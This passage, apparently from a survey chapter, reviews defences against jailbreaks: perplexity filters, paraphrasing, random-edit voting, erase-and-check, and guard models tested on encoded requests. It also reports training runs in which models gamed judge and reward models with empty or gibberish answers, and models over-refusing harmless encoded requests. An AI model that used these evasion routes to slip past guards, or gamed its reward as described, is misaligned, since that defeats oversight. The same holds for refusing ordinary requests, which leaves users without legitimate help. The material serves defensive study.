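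The classifier performed very well, but the ordinary test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they would need data closer to the full range of real conversations. The classifier also relies on attacks being long, which results from how this version of GCG builds them.

Google DeepMind had less success with a filter for Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested it on emails with planted instructions to leak a user's private data. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless emails, the filter detected 75 percent of the attacks containing random tokens on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a further test, 20-token windows worked best, detecting about 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The exact percentages are consistent with samples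 of only 16 to 21 attack strings, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. They measured their false-alarm rate only on emails, and the same threshold could flag far more of a programmer's prompts.

The average detection rate also overstates the protection. A filter that detects three-quarters of the strings still lets a quarter through, and an attacker needs only one that works. In a later test on Gemini 2.0 with the filter in place, the most successful string containing random tokens still worked 97.8 percent of the time. Attackers who know about a filter can also produce less surprising text. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that a perplexity filter that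 had stopped every basic gibberish suffix failed most of the time against such text.

### When attacks are rare

As with activation probes, false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If a service receives one million prompts and ten are gibberish attacks, a filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will stop about 10,000 legitimate requests.

In general, if a share r of prompts are attacks, the filter catches a share d of them, and it flags a share f of ordinary prompts, then

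precision = r d / ( r d + (1 − r) f )

At the 6.3 percent false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured, a filter would raise 63,000 false alarms in this example. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000, and none of these studies shows that a filter can achieve this on real traffic.

False alarms make automatic rejection hard to justify for a general chatbot, though it may be reasonable for a service that expects only short English questions. A provider can also use the perplexity score as a first stage, sending flagged inputs to a slower check instead of refusing them. Jain and colleagues suggest using the score to help identify malicious users, since someone running an automated search might trigger many alarms, while a person who makes a typing error would trigger one.

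### Fluent attacks

In Alon and Kamfonas's test set, the combined classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues' filter also detected none of the natural-language attacks on either Gemini 1.5 model. On Gemini 2.0, the best of these attacks worked 99.8 percent of the time with the filter in place.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited a perplexity filter and five other defenses in August 2026. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that relied on devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. They tested the filter at five thresholds on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The filter never fired in the resulting 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

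The 346 successes include repeats, because each combination of prompt and model appears five times, once per threshold. The filter predictably detected none of them, because the study defines its attacks as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range. The result confirms a limit that Alon and Kamfonas had already described, but doesn't measure how often real attacks are fluent. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the attacks' perplexity was no higher than that of ordinary prompts, so a filter strict enough to stop them would reject most normal traffic.

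### Paraphrasing and retokenizing

Gibberish attacks usually fail if a few of their tokens change. Some defenses use this by slightly altering every prompt, so they don't need to identify the suspicious ones.

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, then gave the protected model the paraphrase, which usually kept the request and dropped the gibberish.

| Model | Attack succeeds, no defense | Attack succeeds, paraphrased | Same requests without a suffix |
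|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it couldn't make a model refuse requests the model would have answered without the suffix. Alpaca complied with nearly everything even without the suffix. It complied slightly less often after paraphrasing, partly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful request.

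The paraphrasing defense lowered the quality of replies to ordinary instructions by 10 to 15 percent, partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when Gemini summarized paraphrased emails, but they expect quality to drop more for complicated prompts with many details. Paraphrasing also requires an additional model call that must finish before the main model can start, whereas a filter can run at the same time as the main model.

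On Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of random-token attacks from 84.4 percent to zero. It also reduced the success rate of one kind of fluent attack from 97.6 to 1 percent, but the other kind still worked 40 percent of the time. Paraphrasing was less effective on Gemini 2.0, where random-token attacks still worked 17.6 percent of the time and the two kinds of fluent attack worked 53.0 and 77.4 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need to retest defenses on each new model.

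Retokenizing, a milder change, can counter unusual token splits by restoring the canonical split. Jain and colleagues instead randomly skipped some of the tokenizer's merges, which broke words into smaller pieces. They expected this to disrupt the token combinations that gibberish suffixes depend on. Skipping 40 percent of merges lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from 79 to 52 percent but did not lower it on Falcon.

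Random retokenizing also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6 to 11 percent. This fits Geh and colleagues' finding that models refuse less reliably when a request is split into tokens in an unusual way. It also hurt ordinary performance, lowering Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval from 54.4 to 47.6 percent. Random retokenizing gave much less protection than paraphrasing.

### Random edits and voting

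*SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defense that makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a vote,

V = 1 if (1/N) Σ J_j > γ, and 0 otherwise

where J_j is 1 if the reply to copy j is a successful jailbreak and γ is the cutoff, such as one half. The user receives one of the replies that agrees with the vote.

Voting amplifies the outcome that is more likely for each copy. If N is 10, γ is one half, and an attack survives the edits 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least six copies are jailbroken is only 0.6 percent. If the attack survives 80 percent of the time, that chance rises to 97 percent, so voting makes the attack more reliable.

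According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), changing 10 percent of the characters in a gibberish suffix reduced attack success to below 1 percent for two of the three types of edit tested. These edits affected only the suffix. In deployment, the suffix's location is unknown, so a defense has to damage the user's real request as well.

The main drawbacks are that every prompt requires N model calls and that replies to harmless prompts get worse. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavorable for random character edits and proposes varying the copies by paraphrasing and similar changes that keep the meaning.

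Erase-and-check, another defense in the August 2026 audit, deletes progressively more tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If a harmful request has a gibberish suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one of the versions will be the plain request, so the defense detects the attack at least as reliably as its filter detects the plain request. This guarantee applies only if the harmful part and the suffix are separate, and the defense requires a filter call for every deletion.

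Pratap and colleagues tested these defenses on the same kinds of fluent jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the two most vulnerable models and the average across all six models.

| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Random character edits, 10 copies | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Paraphrases and similar rewrites, 7 copies | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
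| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |

None of the three made much difference on average, as we would expect for attacks that don't depend on an exact string. A role-play scenario still means the same thing after a few typing errors or a paraphrase. Deleting up to half of each prompt didn't help either, because what remained was still a jailbreak.

The increase on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 percent is more worrying, because it suggests that random edits can make a model less safe. Pratap and colleagues propose that the errors disturb the wording that triggers a refusal but leave the request understandable. Random token splits had a similar effect on Vicuna. But the Phi-4 increase is only modestly significant (p ≈ 0.03), and Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

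### What a low score rules out

A low perplexity score is good evidence that a prompt did not come straight from a search that ignores readability. It isn't evidence that the prompt is safe, or even that the model receives an ordinary input, because unusual token splits and soft prompts can escape the filter. Scrambled sentences and invented scripts would probably score high, but these studies did not test them. Alon and Kamfonas only suggest trying their classifier on encoded messages.

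The filter also doesn't necessarily make attacks harder to construct. On Gemini 2.0, the most successful fluent attack took about 1,600 queries to construct, compared with about 63,000 for the best attack with random tokens. Perplexity filtering blocks the inputs that are easiest to block, and a provider needs other evidence about the rest.

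## Reward models and guard models that read nonsense

Developers usually use another language model, rather than a perplexity filter, to judge whether an answer is good or a request is harmful. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and a guard model checks prompts or replies once the chatbot is in use. Both convert text into tokens and embeddings just as the chatbot does, so strange inputs can mislead them too.

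### How a reward model steers training

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another model, preferred one to the other. The usual training formula treats the scores r_A and r_B as a prediction about which answer is better:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

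A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88 percent.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. GRPO, a common training algorithm, converts each score R_i into an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The chatbot therefore learns to give answers that score well, whether or not a person would like them. Standard GRPO also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, which discourages large changes.

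### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested two open 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

The researchers used two versions of an automated search to produce eight gibberish answers to each of 100 prompts. A gibberish answer won if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

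| Answer | Llama version, average score | Llama version, wins | Qwen version, average score | Qwen version, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama version gave GPT-5's story a score of 30.6 and gave 43.8 to a reply that repeated "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. Under the preference formula, a 13-point lead corresponds to a probability of nearly 1 that the gibberish is the better story.

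Equally long answers made of random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply favor long or strange text. As with the prompts that Cherepanova and Zou studied, the search has to find particular strings. Cutting a string short can also lower its score. In one test on the Llama version, the full 2,048-token answers averaged more than 30 points, but they averaged about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens. The researchers attribute this to length, but the last 256 tokens might contain the pattern that raises the score.

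The study does not show whether the same gibberish works on both reward models, because the researchers ran a separate search for each and did not test one model's gibberish on the other. Both models also come from the same series, so they may share weaknesses that other reward models lack.

### Whether training would drift toward such text

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results expose a fundamental weakness in using reward models as training targets. Their search was a form of reinforcement learning that received only the scores, so they do show that a standard training algorithm can find high-scoring gibberish.

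These experiments don't show that an ordinary chatbot would learn to write gibberish. Their setup made the text unreadable from the start and turned off the KL penalty. An ordinary chatbot starts with readable answers that already score fairly well. Since most gibberish scores badly, slightly garbled answers would probably lower its reward, and training would push it back toward readable ones.

Training runs that used a different kind of judge, a language model asked whether an answer is correct, provide more direct evidence. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run that collapsed without any attacker. The model being trained began to produce only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them.

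*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar result across 20 training runs on math problems. The judge wrongly accepted 13,190 of 160,000 answers, and 88 percent of those were empty. One run produced coherent solutions for 150 steps, but by step 170 it was producing empty strings. Its few other wrongly accepted answers included repetitions of "AuthProvider". After the researchers hardened the judge, it accepted only 74 empty answers in the same number of runs.

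Training can therefore push a model toward text that no person would accept. In these runs, that text was mostly empty or trivial. Such text is much easier than elaborate gibberish for a model to reach from normal writing and for a developer to notice.

### How guard models do on encoded text

In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones about the same topics. They then repeated the test with the requests encoded in 19 different ways. The table shows the share of requests that each guard blocked in plain text and under three of the milder encodings.

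| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98% | 23% | 99% | 45% |
| Look-alike letters | 92% | 39% | 75% | 23% |
| Invisible characters added | 83% | 29% | 71% | 23% |
| Words in reverse order | 65% | 29% | 73% | 29% |

The harmful column alone would be misleading. With look-alike letters, WildGuard blocked fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, but the difference between the two block rates hardly changed (54 points in plain text and 52 with look-alike letters). Llama Guard still blocked most harmful requests, but its difference shrank from 75 to 53 points because it also blocked more harmless ones.

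Llama Guard blocked at most 2 of the 100 harmful requests in each of the 12 ciphers and standard encodings in the test, and WildGuard blocked none.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop with a larger set of 1,879 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 81.6 percent of them in plain English, 32.7 percent in Zulu, 4.8 percent in a simple letter-shifting cipher and 2.6 percent in Base64. These guards have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

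### Three causes of failure

**The guard cannot read the input.** This probably explains the misses on most of the ciphers. Of the 19 encodings, the general-purpose model closest to one guard could not decode 12 at all, and the model closest to the other could not decode 14. A miss does little harm if the main model can't read the request either, but the main model is often much larger than its guard and may be able to read it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case.

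Decoding the text first can help. Yang and colleagues added a step that reverses the three disguises in their test, and also fine-tuned the guard on examples of attacks. Detection rose to 98.7 percent for Base64, 84.9 percent for the cipher and 76.3 percent for Zulu, while false alarms on harmless English prompts rose from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The decoding step works only for disguises the developer has anticipated, and Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms on harmless encoded text.

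A low block rate doesn't prove that a guard failed to read the requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a probe on the guards' activations for plain requests, then applied it to encoded requests. With invisible characters added, about 8 of 100 harmful requests passed Llama Guard even though the probe classified them as harmful. For WildGuard, the number was about 7. Training the guard to give better verdicts might fix those cases, but it can't help if the guard has extracted no meaning from the text.

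Such probes need strict controls. The researchers' first analysis suggested that Llama Guard understood 77 percent of the requests in one cipher and let them all through. But the related general-purpose model could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly responding to surface features. One such feature was prompt length, since the harmful requests were longer on average.

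**The guard reads the input differently from the main model.** Two models with different tokenizers can receive the same text as different sequences of vectors. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how inserting characters into a word breaks it into fragments, which makes a judge model less likely to recognize harmful content. The main model may handle fragmented text better. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B solved 91.4 percent of grade-school math problems when every character was a separate token, compared with 94.1 percent normally.

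Two guard models can classify the same text very differently. Under one character substitution, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. Neither guard's activations gave a reliable enough signal to explain the difference.

Soft prompts and altered images reach the main model as vectors and never appear as text, so improving how well a text guard interprets text can't help it detect them.

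### Checking the reply

A reply is usually ordinary text even when the input is not, so checking the reply can help with all three causes. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran the same guards on prompts and replies, using 417 harmful requests. When an attack hid the requests in computer code, LlamaGuard flagged 39 percent of the prompts to GPT-4o and 85 percent of the replies, and only 13 percent passed both checks.

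Checking the reply sometimes catches fewer attacks than checking the input. In an attack that escalated over several readable messages, LlamaGuard flagged 95 percent of the inputs but only 11 percent of the replies, although GPT-4 judged 43 percent of the attacks successful. Xin and colleagues' results therefore support checking both inputs and replies.

An attacker can also ask for a disguised reply, for example one that replaces the names of chemicals with harmless words. A guard that reads only the reply may then find nothing wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. Testers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system that checked prompts and replies separately.

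The newer system failed twice in 226,000 attempts, about half the older system's failure rate. At the older rate, there would have been only about four failures, so the drop could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation given that a two-stage version that uses less compute had nearly the same rate, with 5 failures in 569,000 attempts.

Disguises can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one such attack and to 32.3 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

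### Using the main model's activations

A guard classifier that uses the main model's activations avoids differences in tokenization and reading ability between the guard and the main model, and it can cover inputs that aren't text. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained one on activations from Llama-3.3-70B. Its average accuracy was 73.1 percent across 20 ciphers and encodings, compared with 86.2 percent across 53 natural languages. With a different model, the same method reached 88.3 percent accuracy on harmful images.

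The cipher result is hard to interpret. Several of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them doesn't measure false alarms. The classifier also did fairly well on some languages and ciphers in which the main model could barely tell positive from negative sentences. It may have detected harm without fully understanding the text, or relied on surface features, as the probe in *Unread or Unenforced* did. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the main model doesn't understand the input.

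Two other studies differ on how much activations help. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* found that probes caught more ciphered attacks, with fewer false alarms, than a leading model asked to look for hidden messages. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports no advantage over the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. One monitor made the same mistake as Qwen3-8B, which refused a harmless request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". That request is in plain English, where refusals usually work. Activations are more useful when a model understands a disguised request but fails to refuse it.

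### Refusing unreadable input

The simplest remedy is to refuse anything the model can't read, but this also blocks harmless requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral-7B on requests written in a special set of bold characters that it could not read. The model refused all 100 harmful requests and all 100 harmless ones, so a benchmark with only the harmful requests would have given it a perfect score.

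Models also refuse strange text that they can read. The four models in the study could decode 88 to 98 percent of requests written in look-alike letters, but most of the models refused harmless requests far more often when they were written this way.

| Model | Plain text, harmful | Plain text, harmless | Look-alike letters, harmful | Look-alike letters, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
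| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Each encoded request came with an announcement that it was encoded. In two of the four models, this announcement, rather than the encoded text itself, caused most of the lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Few people write in look-alike letters for legitimate reasons, so a provider might accept these refusals. A rule that also caught code, rare languages or bad spelling would block more legitimate requests.
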